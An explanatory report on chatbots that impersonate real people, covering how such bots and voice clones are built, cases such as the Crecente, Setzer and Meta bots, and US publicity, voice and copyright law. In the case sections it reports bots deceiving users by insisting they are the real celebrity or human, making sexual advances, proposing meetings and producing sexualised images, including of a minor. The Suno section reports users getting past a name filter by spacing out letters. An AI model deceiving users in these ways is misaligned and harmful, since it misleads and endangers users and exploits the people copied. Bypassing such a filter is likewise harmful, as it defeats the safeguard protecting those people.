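# Unauthorised chatbot copies of real people: publicity rights, voice law, detection and platform enforcement

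## What is an impersonation bot, and how is one made?

An impersonation bot is a chatbot that presents itself as a particular real person without that person's permission. It answers under the person's name, usually beside their photograph and sometimes aloud in a voice like theirs. A person's name, looks, voice, manner and life story make up their persona, the traits by which others recognise them. A bot can copy all or part of a persona. A chatbot can be an impersonation bot without fooling anyone, and many users know they are talking to software.

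Most of these bots are hosted on platforms, companies that let the public set up a chatbot by filling in a form and then run the model that writes its replies. The person who fills in the form is the bot's creator. The best-studied platform is Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021. It had over 20 million monthly users by October 2024. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million of its bots between July 2024 and January 2025. Among the 2.1 million with English greetings, they counted 2.2 billion interactions with bots of real people, roughly two thirds of them K-pop singers and the rest athletes, YouTubers and other celebrities. The figure is an estimate because they used software to match names. They also took at most five bots from each creator, which suggests that the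 true total was higher. They did not check whether anyone had given permission.

Some similar-looking bots raise different problems. Licensed celebrity bots are made with the celebrity's agreement. Meta, for example, built one persona with the influencer Kendall Jenner, as Reuters reported in *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025). Such bots can still do harm. A 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive issues fell and died on his way to meet a variant of that persona, which had invited him to New York. Bots of fictional characters are mostly a copyright matter. In late 2024 Character.AI deleted a large batch of Harry Potter and Game of Thrones bots and cited copyright law, according to Harrison Dupré in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*. However, a bot of a film character may also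 copy a real person if it uses the actor's own face or voice. A bot that poses as an unnamed doctor or therapist does not copy a real person, but it falsely claims a profession. One called "Psychologist" had 197 million chats in Lee and Joseph's data.

### Filling in the form

To make a bot on Character.AI, a creator clicks "Create", enters a name, tagline, description, greeting and "definition", then picks a voice, according to Digital Trends' *How to use voice in Character.AI*. The creator can also upload a picture. The definition is by far the largest field, with room for 32,000 characters of free text. To copy a real person, a creator might enter the person's full name, upload a press photo, write a few lines about their career and temperament, and add sample exchanges and a greeting in their style.

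Visitors see one part of this form and the model receives another. According to *The Basics*, the guide from rival platform JanitorAI, the image and biography appear on the bot's public page, and the biography has no effect on the replies. The model receives the "personality" box, which holds traits, appearance, backstory and any sample dialogue. The user guide for Storychat, another character service, makes the same distinction. JanitorAI also lets the name on the public page differ from the name the bot uses in conversation. A bot can therefore have an innocuous public title while the text sent to the model names a real person, or show a real person's face while the model receives almost nothing about them.

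Creators often write very little. Only 33% of the bots that Lee and Joseph collected had a long description, and 4% had a definition. Both shares could be underestimates, because a scraper collects only what creators leave visible. For a famous person, a name and a greeting may be enough for the model to imitate them.

### How the model turns the form into replies

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so before each reply the platform assembles a document containing the character's name, description and setting, as much of the conversation as will fit, and the visitor's latest message. The model then writes what that character would plausibly say next. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, the documentation of a program that connects user-written characters to a language model of the user's choice, lists which pieces go in and when. The name and description go to the model with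 every request. The greeting goes in once, at the start, and most models pick up its style and keep to it. Sample dialogue stays until the conversation has filled the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time, and then drops out block by block. In a long chat, the bot's manner therefore depends less on the creator's examples and more on what the visitor and the model have already written.

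None of this alters the model, which needs no extra training on the person. A model trained on a large part of the public internet has already learned from interviews, profiles and fan pages of anyone famous, so the creator only has to identify the right person. Inworld, a company that makes software for AI characters, advises creators who want a real public figure to enter the full name so that the AI can connect the character to that person. Its form still has a box for a link to the person's Wikipedia page, but Inworld now tells creators to leave it blank because it is no longer needed.

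In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) tested this method by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the first paragraph of a speaker's Wikipedia article and a question the speaker had faced on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They did this for 112 speakers and showed the results to 948 British adults, who believed that every answer was real. Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the machine's answers as more authentic than the speakers' own, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The gap shrank to about a fifth of a standard deviation when they saw both answers side by side. Some of the advantage surely comes from polish, since the real speakers were talking live on television and the model was not. But raters also responded to whether an answer fitted the speaker, as they gave real answers lower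 ratings when the researchers attached them to the wrong person. More troublingly, raters found about half of the machine's answers different in substance from what the person had actually said, and this made them no less believable. A bot of a politician can therefore express opinions the politician never held and still be convincing.

Private people are harder to copy, because the model has read little or nothing about them. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of 12 ordinary individuals on 114 people who knew them. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes and then decided whether the other party was their acquaintance or an AI. The best prompted model, given instructions, a sample of the person's messages and a store of facts drawn from their message history, passed as the real person in 25% of chats. A much smaller model trained on the person's messages,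 with the same kind of memory, passed in 44%. The real people passed in only 71%. Training on as few as 500 examples roughly matched the best prompted model, and the computing cost less than five dollars. The prompted models dated from 2024 and were often detected because they sounded too enthusiastic, so newer ones would probably do better. Copying a private person is limited by access to their messages, and an ex-partner or a classmate may have plenty.

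### Giving the bot a voice

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. On Character.AI, a creator uploads a clear clip of 10 to 15 seconds, names the voice and attaches it to a bot. Current systems need less audio. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a family of speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba that clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

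The short clip is enough because most of the learning has happened beforehand. The Qwen models learned how human voices in general turn text into sound by training on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. To copy a new voice, they need only a description of how that speaker differs from others. A component called a speaker encoder converts the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. The main model takes the embedding and the text and predicts a sequence of sound codes, with 12.5 steps for each second of speech in the faster version. At each step, one code carries mainly the content and fifteen more add acoustic detail. A decoder turns the codes into audio. In a second method, the model receives the clip with its transcript and continues in the same voice, which better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The fastest version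 starts speaking within about a tenth of a second, quick enough for a live call.

Qwen Team released the models under a licence that lets anyone download and run them, so people can clone a voice without going through a platform that might question the request. Voice cloning is also spreading to video generators. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), one small extra layer and a short round of training taught a video generator to copy a voice from a brief recording. On a test with 30 speakers, its voices matched the originals more closely than the voices from five strong speech-only systems did. The ethics statement of the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another voice model, lists impersonation and non-consensual voice synthesis among the risks.

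A bot can also sound like someone without using a recording of them. Qwen's models have preset voices and can build a new voice from a written description, so a creator can specify an age, accent and roughness and keep trying until the voice resembles the person they want to imitate. This is a sound-alike, an imitation that need not copy any recording. Character.AI has a searchable library of voices that other users have made public, and a creator who picks one may not know whether the uploader recorded themselves, a friend or a film star. Listeners may be unable to tell a clone, a sound-alike and a library voice apart, though the law may treat them differently.

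### Who contributes what

People visit an impersonation bot because of the person it copies, who takes no part in making it. The creator chooses that person, uploads the picture and writes the text. The visitor, usually called the user, steers the conversation with each message and so helps shape what the bot produces.

The platform provides the form, publishes the bot, helps people find it and assembles the text that goes to the model. It also keeps the conversations, which can outlast the company. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI was bankrupt. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* that adult users' chat histories will pass to the buyer if a court approves the sale.

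A company other than the platform may supply the language model or the voice software. That supplier provides the general ability to imitate, including any information about famous people that the model learned in training. Character.AI built its own language models at first, but stopped in 2024 after a $2.7 billion deal with Google.

One party can fill several of these roles. Someone who runs SillyTavern at home is creator, user and something close to a platform. Sometimes there is no separate bot for the person being imitated. Cole (2026), in *No One Is Like This*, reported in November that Muse, a Meta chatbot, exchanged sexual messages while playing real people. A user named Vanniall wanted to see whether it would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, but it encouraged her.

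### The Crecente, Setzer and Meta bots

Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. On 2 October 2024 a Google alert led her father, Drew Crecente, to a Character.AI bot with her full name and yearbook photo, as The Washington Post reported in *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). The bot's profile wrongly described her as a video game journalist. Her uncle Brian Crecente founded the games site Kotaku, and her father suspected that an automatically written biography had mixed the two up. The bot was a general-purpose assistant, and its listing, which the Daily Dot (2024) quoted, offered help with games, technology, writing and editing. Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024) reported that it had been used in at least 69 chats by the time the family found it. Character.AI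 deleted the bot after her uncle complained on X. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that this was "not quite impersonation", since visitors could see they were talking to an AI, but that it was not a parody either. Drew Crecente objected to a company hosting his daughter's name and face, and possibly earning from them, and this objection applies even if the bot deceived no one.

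Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI bot of a Game of Thrones character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In March 2025 she discovered that the same site was hosting a bot of her son, and her lawyers soon found several more (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*). The bots used his name, his picture and his life story, which the lawsuit had made public. Their opening lines joked about his death; one read "his AI gf broke up with him". According to the lawyers, one bot also offered calls in his voice. Character.AI removed the bots for violating its terms.

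The Meta case is much larger, and the company was more directly involved. In August 2025 Reuters found dozens of flirtatious bots of celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez, on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. None of the four had given permission. Users had made many of the bots with Meta's own tool, and some carried a "parody" label. Over several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted they were the real stars, made sexual advances and proposed meetings. When asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of them in lingerie. A bot of a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

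A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three of the celebrity bots herself, two of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Counters on her bots showed more than 10 million interactions in total, but that includes invented characters such as a dominatrix, so the celebrity bots' share is unknown. The public was using her bots, but Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, described them as product testing. He blamed the lingerie images on failures to enforce company policy.

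Bots still claim to be the real person. In November 2026, the legal scholar Phillips asked an Oscar Wilde bot on Character.AI whether it was human, and its reply included "I am quite human, I assure you" (*The Ticker Tape*).

### The legal terms

In the United States, the oldest claim against such a bot is the right of publicity, a person's right under state law to control commercial use of their identity. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that California's version exempts entirely new work, but he doubted that Meta's bots qualified.

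Newer statutes use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made copy of a person's voice or looks. Each law defines it differently, and a bot that only produces text under someone's name may contain no such copy.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields online services from liability for content that others supply, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Congress wrote it for websites that display what their users post. The creator of an impersonation bot may supply a name, a photograph and two sentences, while the platform's model writes every reply.

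## When does a bot with a real person's name and face violate the right of publicity?

A bot that carries a singer's name and photograph plainly uses the singer's identity, so the parties usually dispute whether the use was commercial, which states define differently. About 36 American states recognise a right of publicity through court decisions, statutes or both, according to *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023), a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Most of the others allow a similar claim for invasion of privacy.

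### The rules in California and New York

California has two rules, and a claimant can sue under both. One is judge-made common law. It requires the claimant to show that the defendant used the claimant's identity without consent, appropriated their name or likeness to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise", and caused an injury. On its face, "or otherwise" covers a defendant who gained only attention, though most of the leading cases concern advertising.

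The other rule, section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, is narrower. It applies to anyone who, without prior consent, knowingly uses another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or to advertise or sell something. The claimant must also prove a direct connection between the use and the commercial purpose, as Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off* (2023) explains. Uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns are exempt. Showing someone's picture near paid advertising does not by itself make the use commercial.

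A claimant who wins under section 3344 receives $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from the use. The court may also award punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so claimants also take a financial risk by suing. Claimants cannot easily collect the $750 for each use. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put one man's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without permission. He asked for $750 for each certificate, about $10.5 million, and a California appeals court allowed a single payment of $750. On that reasoning, a person copied by a bot might be entitled to only one $750 minimum, even if the bot had a million chats.

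New York has no common-law right of publicity, so living people rely on two sections of its Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without written consent. Section 51 also covers voice, and lets the person sue for damages and a court order stopping the use. The defendant's knowledge matters only for punitive damages. The claimant has one year to sue. The legislature passed the law in 1903, after the state's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose face a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertisements without her consent. New York courts read "trade" narrowly and generally exclude news and creative works.

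In some states the use of a likeness is enough for liability, while others require an advertisement or solicitation, according to Quinn Emanuel. Illinois law covers advertising, fundraising and the sale of products, and protects any attribute that would identify a person to an ordinary viewer or listener. Florida's Supreme Court took a narrower view of commercial use in 2005, when relatives of the fishermen portrayed in *The Perfect Storm* sued over the film. It held that the film itself was not a commercial use because it did not promote a product or service. For a chatbot, the main question under these laws is whether the bot is itself a product or is content on a site that makes money.

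### Taking an identity without a name or photograph

Samsung ran a magazine advertisement for video recorders that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not agreed to the advertisement and sued. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344. It let her common-law claim go to a jury, which later awarded her $403,000.

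The judges reasoned that the wig, gown and board each meant little alone but together left little doubt about who the robot was meant to be. They refused to limit the right to a "laundry list" of ways to take an identity, because a clever advertiser would find one not on the list. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the decision made it unlawful to remind the public of a celebrity.

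A creator might leave out a singer's name and picture but call the bot "Queen of the Bayou" and describe her home town, stage costume, divorce and biggest hit. If visitors recognise the singer, she may have a claim under California common law. Section 3344 and the New York statute would probably not help her, because the bot doesn't use her name, picture or voice. A bot described only as "a sad country singer" identifies nobody, so it would not violate anyone's right of publicity.

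The creator could also put the singer's real name in the text that only the model receives. Visitors would then recognise her from the replies, and the hidden name would be good evidence that the creator intended the resemblance. Still, *White* settles only whose identity the defendant took, because Samsung was selling video recorders and nobody doubted that its use was commercial.

### A free fan bot on a subscription platform

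Suppose a fan sets up a bot of Dana Reyes, an invented singer who lives in Los Angeles. Neither the fan nor the platform hosting the bot has asked her permission. The fan enters her full name, uploads a press photo and writes a greeting in her style. The bot is free to talk to, and the fan earns nothing from it. The platform sells a $10 monthly subscription that gives users faster replies and longer memory with every bot on the site.

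The fan has used Reyes's identity by putting her name and face on the page without her consent. A "parody" or "unofficial" label is not a substitute for that consent. Injury is also not hard to allege, because companies make licensed celebrity bots and Reyes can claim the fee she might have charged.

Reyes's claim is weaker on what the fan gained. Under the common law she can argue that popularity on the site is an advantage, even if it brings in no money. Under section 3344, the fan certainly acted knowingly, having typed in her name, but sold and advertised nothing. The bot therefore has no direct connection to a commercial purpose, and the same problem would probably defeat a New York claim. That connection would exist if the fan charged for access, linked the bot to a shop or took a share of the platform's revenue. Even then Reyes might recover little, because many creators are anonymous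 and few have much money.

The platform has money, but it can argue that the fan, not the company, used Reyes's identity. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a California appeals court rejected a rapper's publicity claim over advertisements that Facebook ran beside users' hostile pages about him. The advertisements did not use his name or likeness, and Facebook had not created the pages. A chatbot platform, by contrast, lists Reyes in its search results, and its own software writes every reply as her. *Cross* does not settle whether that amounts to using her identity.

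The platform gains an advantage from Reyes through subscriptions and time spent on the site. The direct connection that section 3344 requires is harder to prove, because the company would say that it sells one subscription for millions of bots and that nobody buys it because of her. Her case would be much stronger if an upgrade button appeared inside her bot's chat, and stronger still if her picture were in an advertisement for the app. Records of how many visitors subscribed while talking to her bot could also help, and she could demand them in a lawsuit.

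The platform can argue that no employee had noticed this bot among millions. That argument weakens once Reyes's lawyers write to complain, and lack of knowledge does not prevent liability under the common law or in New York. The platform also cannot rely on the fan for consent. Its terms may require the fan to promise that they hold the necessary rights, but that promise binds the fan and cannot replace Reyes's permission. Her injury is the same lost fee. In New York, a bot that forms part of a paid service looks more like "trade" than the fan's unpaid hobby does. The platform may still have a free-speech defence or protection under Section 230.

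Meta could not blame an outside user for the Taylor Swift bots that one of its own product leaders made.

### Young v. NeoCortext

A case about a face-swapping app is the best guide to how a court might treat the platform. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued NeoCortext in April 2023 over Reface, which lets users put their own faces onto clips of celebrities. The free version stamps each result "made with reface app", and users must subscribe to remove it. A subscription costs $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life, according to Piracy Monitor's *Appeals Court upholds right to protect likeness against unpermitted use*. Young argued under section 3344 that the stamped clips of him were advertisements for the subscription.

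NeoCortext tried to end the case early with a motion under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants get weak lawsuits that target their speech dismissed. The district court denied the motion in September 2023, and the Ninth Circuit's *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) upheld the denial in December 2024.

The appeals judges held that, even if the statute requires knowledge of a specific person, they could infer that NeoCortext knew it was using Young from his allegations that its database was searchable by name and included him. They also rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced his claim. Copyright law overrides state claims that duplicate it, but Young was complaining about the use of his likeness in advertising, not the copying of a film clip. The court left open NeoCortext's transformative-use defence, which protects works that turn a likeness into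 something sufficiently new, because a jury could find that clips of Young in his familiar role added too little.

Several of these findings would help Reyes, because chatbot platforms have directories searchable by name and many use free chats to sell a paid tier. But NeoCortext collected its clips itself, while a chatbot platform receives names and pictures from creators, so a court could be slower to infer that the company knew about a particular person. The decision also has limited weight because the judges had to assume that Young's allegations were true, and their unpublished ruling does not bind later courts. It sent the case back to the district court, as Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported, without deciding whether NeoCortext had broken the law.

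### Isbell v. Suno

Reface used actual footage of Young. The musicians suing Suno, whose software generates songs from text prompts, argue that a company can also take someone's identity by training a model to respond to their name. Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts on 31 August 2026. Their complaint, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), relies on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico and on Illinois's biometric privacy law. The plaintiffs bring 17 counts and seek no specific sum, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

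The musicians call the artist's name a "retrieval key". Their lawyers typed only artists' names into Suno. "Ed Calle", the name of a saxophonist who lives in Florida, produced two Latin jazz songs with pictures of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. "Buddy guy" produced a slow Chicago blues song whose vocals, the lawyers argue, resemble Buddy Guy's own. Since they entered only the name, they reason, the rest must come from what Suno built into the model. They do not claim that any song copies a recording. They also argue that the wrong lies in how Suno designed the product, before any user types a prompt.

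On 3 November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects the use of an artist's name as shorthand for a sound, as when a producer asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). They said that the software converts names into descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". They also argued that Congress chose not to protect artistic style and that states cannot do so under another name. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) summarises other defences, including that typing a prompt is the user's act and that Suno's training data has no field for artists' names.

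Much of the musicians' evidence is consistent with Suno's account, since software that turned a blues singer's name into the tag "blues" would also produce a blues song. The workarounds are harder for Suno to explain. The complaint describes users getting past the name filter by typing "t a y l o r s w i f t". A later filing alleges that the prompt "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name, accent included, in the lyrics, which genre tags alone would not explain.

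The later filing, an amended complaint of 24 November, brought the number of plaintiffs to 20. The new plaintiffs include The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Adding them answers Suno's objection that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where none of them lived, or on behalf of dead artists. The amended complaint also covers Suno's newest model, v6, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians reply that a label's licence for a recording does not include the artist's identity.

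The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion "in light of" the musicians' new filing, which had replaced the complaint the motion attacked. Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint. The judge did not decide whether Suno had used anyone's identity or whether publicity law covers AI training. The order therefore does not support Houghton (2026), who in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* took the denial as a sign that name-based prompting was becoming a major legal liability.

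Reyes would have a simpler case than Isbell because the bot displays her name and answers as her, so a platform could hardly claim that "Dana Reyes" was shorthand for a genre. The Suno case matters for chatbots mainly because of the dispute over who uses the identity when someone types a name. If a court accepts that a company uses an identity by building a model that responds to it, platforms could no longer put all the blame on creators. Firms that only supply the model might also face claims.

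### Private people

Reyes can point to a fee she lost, but most people have never been paid for their name, and courts have traditionally required a claimant's identity to have financial value. Quinn Emanuel describes some loosening of this requirement in cases about social media. In 2011, for example, a federal judge in California let Facebook users sue over advertisements that told their friends which brands they had "liked". Their endorsements had value to Facebook, and that value did not have to come from talent or fame. But a bot that a former partner makes of a nurse or a student usually advertises nothing, so the person copied may not be able to claim even California's $750 minimum.

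Privacy law can be a better fit than the right of publicity. Many states recognise a claim for appropriating someone's name or likeness that compensates hurt feelings as well as lost income, and some do not require a commercial purpose. A claim for public disclosure of private facts, such as those in an ex-partner's messages, normally requires a wide audience, so a bot that one person runs at home would not qualify. A false light claim covers highly offensive false impressions of a person, but New York, Texas and Florida do not recognise it.

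Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms the person's reputation and reaches at least one other person. A private individual generally has to prove only that the defendant was careless about whether the statement was true. A public figure must show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A bot of a named teacher that "confesses" to an affair with a pupil could meet the test. The defendant would argue that visitors knew they were reading machine-generated fiction, but that argument is weaker if the bot insists it is the real person.

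The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, also forbids uses of an identity that are likely to mislead the public about someone's endorsement or affiliation. The claimant needs a commercial interest to protect, which excludes most private people, and performers can lose too. The drag performer Vicky Vox sued Netflix over an animated likeness that appeared in a ten-second scene of the comedy *Q-Force*, a trailer and a promotional image. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim in *Hara v. Netflix* (Sanchez, 2025). It applied a test that gives creative works extra protection when they do not use the likeness as a brand (Mondaq, *Hara v. Netflix, Inc*). An impersonation bot that says it is the real person is more misleading than a cartoon cameo, but a platform could still argue that character chat is a creative work.

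### The families of the dead

American law generally does not recognise defamation of the dead, and most privacy claims belong only to the living. About 25 states recognise some right of publicity after death, by Quinn Emanuel's count. The right lasts 40 years in New York, 50 in Texas and 70 in California. The outcome can depend on where the person lived at death. Marilyn Monroe's heirs lost in 2012 because the Ninth Circuit found that her home had been New York, which had no such right when she died in 1962.

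New York and California protect a dead person's identity only if it had commercial value at the time of death or because of it. Texas also accepts value that arises later. There, Jennifer Crecente's father would have to show that her name and yearbook photo had become commercially valuable since her death. The small number of chats with her bot would make that difficult.

Megan Garcia faces a different obstacle under Florida's publicity statute. After a person dies, the statute gives control of their publicity rights to anyone they had authorised in writing, and otherwise to a surviving spouse or children. It does not list parents, and Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died.

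## Is it unlawful to sound like someone when no recording was copied?

In California, a company can be liable for imitating a famous singer in an advertisement even if it copied none of the singer's recordings. Bette Midler and Tom Waits established that rule by suing over 1980s commercials that used other singers to imitate them. Synthetic speech makes the question harder, because a computer voice can resemble someone by design, through its training data or by coincidence.

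### Sinatra, Midler and Waits

Nancy Sinatra was the first well-known singer to bring such a claim, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Sinatra v. Goodyear* (1970). Goodyear, which was selling tyres it called "wide boots", had licensed her 1966 hit "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" from its copyright owner and had other women sing it in commercials. Sinatra said that the public identified the song with her and that the singers were deliberately imitating her voice and style. But Goodyear had paid for the song, and if a performer could block a licensed use because listeners associated the song with her, the copyright owner would have little left to license.

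In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted 1970s hits for a series of car commercials. It called Midler's manager about "Do You Want to Dance", and he turned the job down as soon as he learned it was a commercial. The agency then licensed the song and hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It told Hedwig to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture, but several people told Midler it sounded exactly like her.

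The trial judge compared the agency's conduct to that of a thief but found no law against it. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling. Unlike Sinatra, Midler claimed no rights in the song and objected to the imitation of her voice. The judges called a voice "as distinctive and personal as a face" and added that the agency would hardly have asked her to sing if her voice had no value to it.

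Midler won under the broader common-law rule but lost under section 3344, California's publicity statute. The voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, so Ford had not used Midler's, and the judges read "likeness" to mean a visual image.

The judges kept their rule narrow. The claimant must be a professional singer with a distinctive and widely known voice, and the defendant must have deliberately imitated it to sell a product. At trial in 1989, a jury awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

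Waits's case defined those words more precisely. To advertise a new flavour of Doritos, Frito-Lay's agency wanted a radio commercial modelled on his song "Step Right Up", which makes fun of sales patter. Waits had a rasping voice and publicly refused to do commercials. The agency hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent about ten years perfecting an imitation of him. At the recording session, a nervous producer asked Carter for a version that sounded less like Waits. A lawyer warned the agency that it could be sued. Frito-Lay heard both versions and chose the closer imitation.

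The trial judge told the jury that a voice is distinctive if it has qualities that identify it with a particular singer, and widely known if many people over a fairly large area know it. Waits did not have to be a superstar. People familiar with his voice had to have believed that he was singing in the commercial; merely being reminded of him was not enough.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's award of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The compensation consisted of $100,000 for the fee Waits could have charged, $200,000 for the injury to his feelings and $75,000 for damage to his reputation. The court struck out another $100,000 for false endorsement under the Lanham Act because it duplicated the compensation. The commercial had hurt Waits's feelings by making him look like a hypocrite. A bot that speaks in someone's voice could do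 similar harm by expressing opinions the person rejects.

### Copyright law and imitation

American copyright law expressly allows sound-alike recordings. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating the recorded sounds, but not from independently recording an imitation, however close. A congressional report on the 1976 Act confirmed that a performer could set out to imitate another's performance as exactly as possible without infringing copyright.

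Companies accused of copying a voice argue from this that a state cannot forbid an imitation that Congress chose to allow. This is a form of preemption, the copyright defence that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Young v. NeoCortext*. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained the Ninth Circuit's two-part test in *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over a Google product. Copyright displaces a state claim only if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to a copyright owner's. Midler's claim survived under the first part because copyright covers works in a fixed form, such as a song or a recording, and a voice has no fixed form.

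Performers fail the test when they complain only about the use of an existing recording. The singer Debra Laws sued Sony for putting a sample of her song into another artist's track, and in 2006 the Ninth Circuit held that copyright displaced her claim. In 1996 a California appeals court ruled the same way against actors who objected to the distribution of a film containing their performances. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reached a similar result in 2020 in 50 Cent's suit against Rick Ross for rapping over a sample of "In Da Club".

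A performer can therefore have a better state-law claim against someone who imitates her than against someone who plays her recording. This affects how lawyers draft complaints about AI voices. If they emphasise that the company copied recordings to train its model, they invite a preemption defence. They can avoid that defence by emphasising that the product sounds like their client, but they then have to prove that the resemblance was deliberate.

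### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, a couple who work as voice actors in New York, sold recordings to anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. He received $1,200 and she $400. They say the clients turned out to work for Lovo, a Californian company that sells AI voice-overs, and had promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. In 2023 the couple heard a podcast about AI whose guest, a chatbot, spoke in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They concluded that Lovo was offering clones of their voices to its customers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

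In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. He dismissed the couple's Lanham Act claims because that law protects signs that identify who is behind a product, and these voices were the product itself, sold under invented names to customers who had never heard of Lehrman or Sage. He also dismissed the copyright claim over the clones' speech, because under section 114(b) new speech that imitates a recorded voice does not infringe the recording. The claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its software on the recordings failed because it lacked detail.

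The judge let the couple pursue claims for breach of contract, for deceptive business practices under New York consumer law, and for the use of their voices under sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. Part of the copyright claim, over Lovo's use of original recordings, also survived. The judge was ruling on allegations, and Lovo can still contest the facts.

For someone copied by a chatbot, the Civil Rights Law claim matters most. Lovo argued that the statute did not cover synthetic copies of a voice, but the judge disagreed. The statute does not require the voice to be famous, so an unknown actor can sue in New York but would probably have no claim under California's common law.

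However, Lovo had the actors' recordings, and it is less clear whether "voice" in the New York statute also covers a sound-alike when no recording was used. A claimant could cite a 1984 case in which Jacqueline Onassis stopped Christian Dior from using a lookalike model in an advertisement. The statute then protected only a person's name, portrait or picture, and the court held that a photograph of the lookalike counted as a picture of Onassis. By the same reasoning, a sound-alike's voice could count as the voice of the person imitated.

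### Greene v. Google

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. Google's NotebookLM can turn documents into a podcast in which two AI hosts, one male and one female, discuss them. After Google added this feature in September 2024, friends began messaging Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to the company, which he had not, according to TheWrap.

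Greene sued Google in a California court on 23 January 2026 (Greene, *Complaint*). He brought four claims, under section 3344 and the common-law right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. He alleges that Google trained its voice model on his broadcasts and that, whatever technical means it used, it deliberately made the male host sound so similar to him that ordinary listeners believed they were hearing him.

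Google called the allegations "baseless", according to Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him*. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that a Google spokesman, José Castañeda, said the voice is based on a paid professional actor. If that is true, Greene's section 3344 claim has the same weakness as Midler's, because the voice would belong to the actor, as the voice in the Ford commercial belonged to Hedwig. Greene's common-law claim could still succeed if Google chose or coached the actor to sound like him. The best evidence on that point would be the casting brief, the recording session notes and the actor's untreated recordings, which Greene can demand in the lawsuit.

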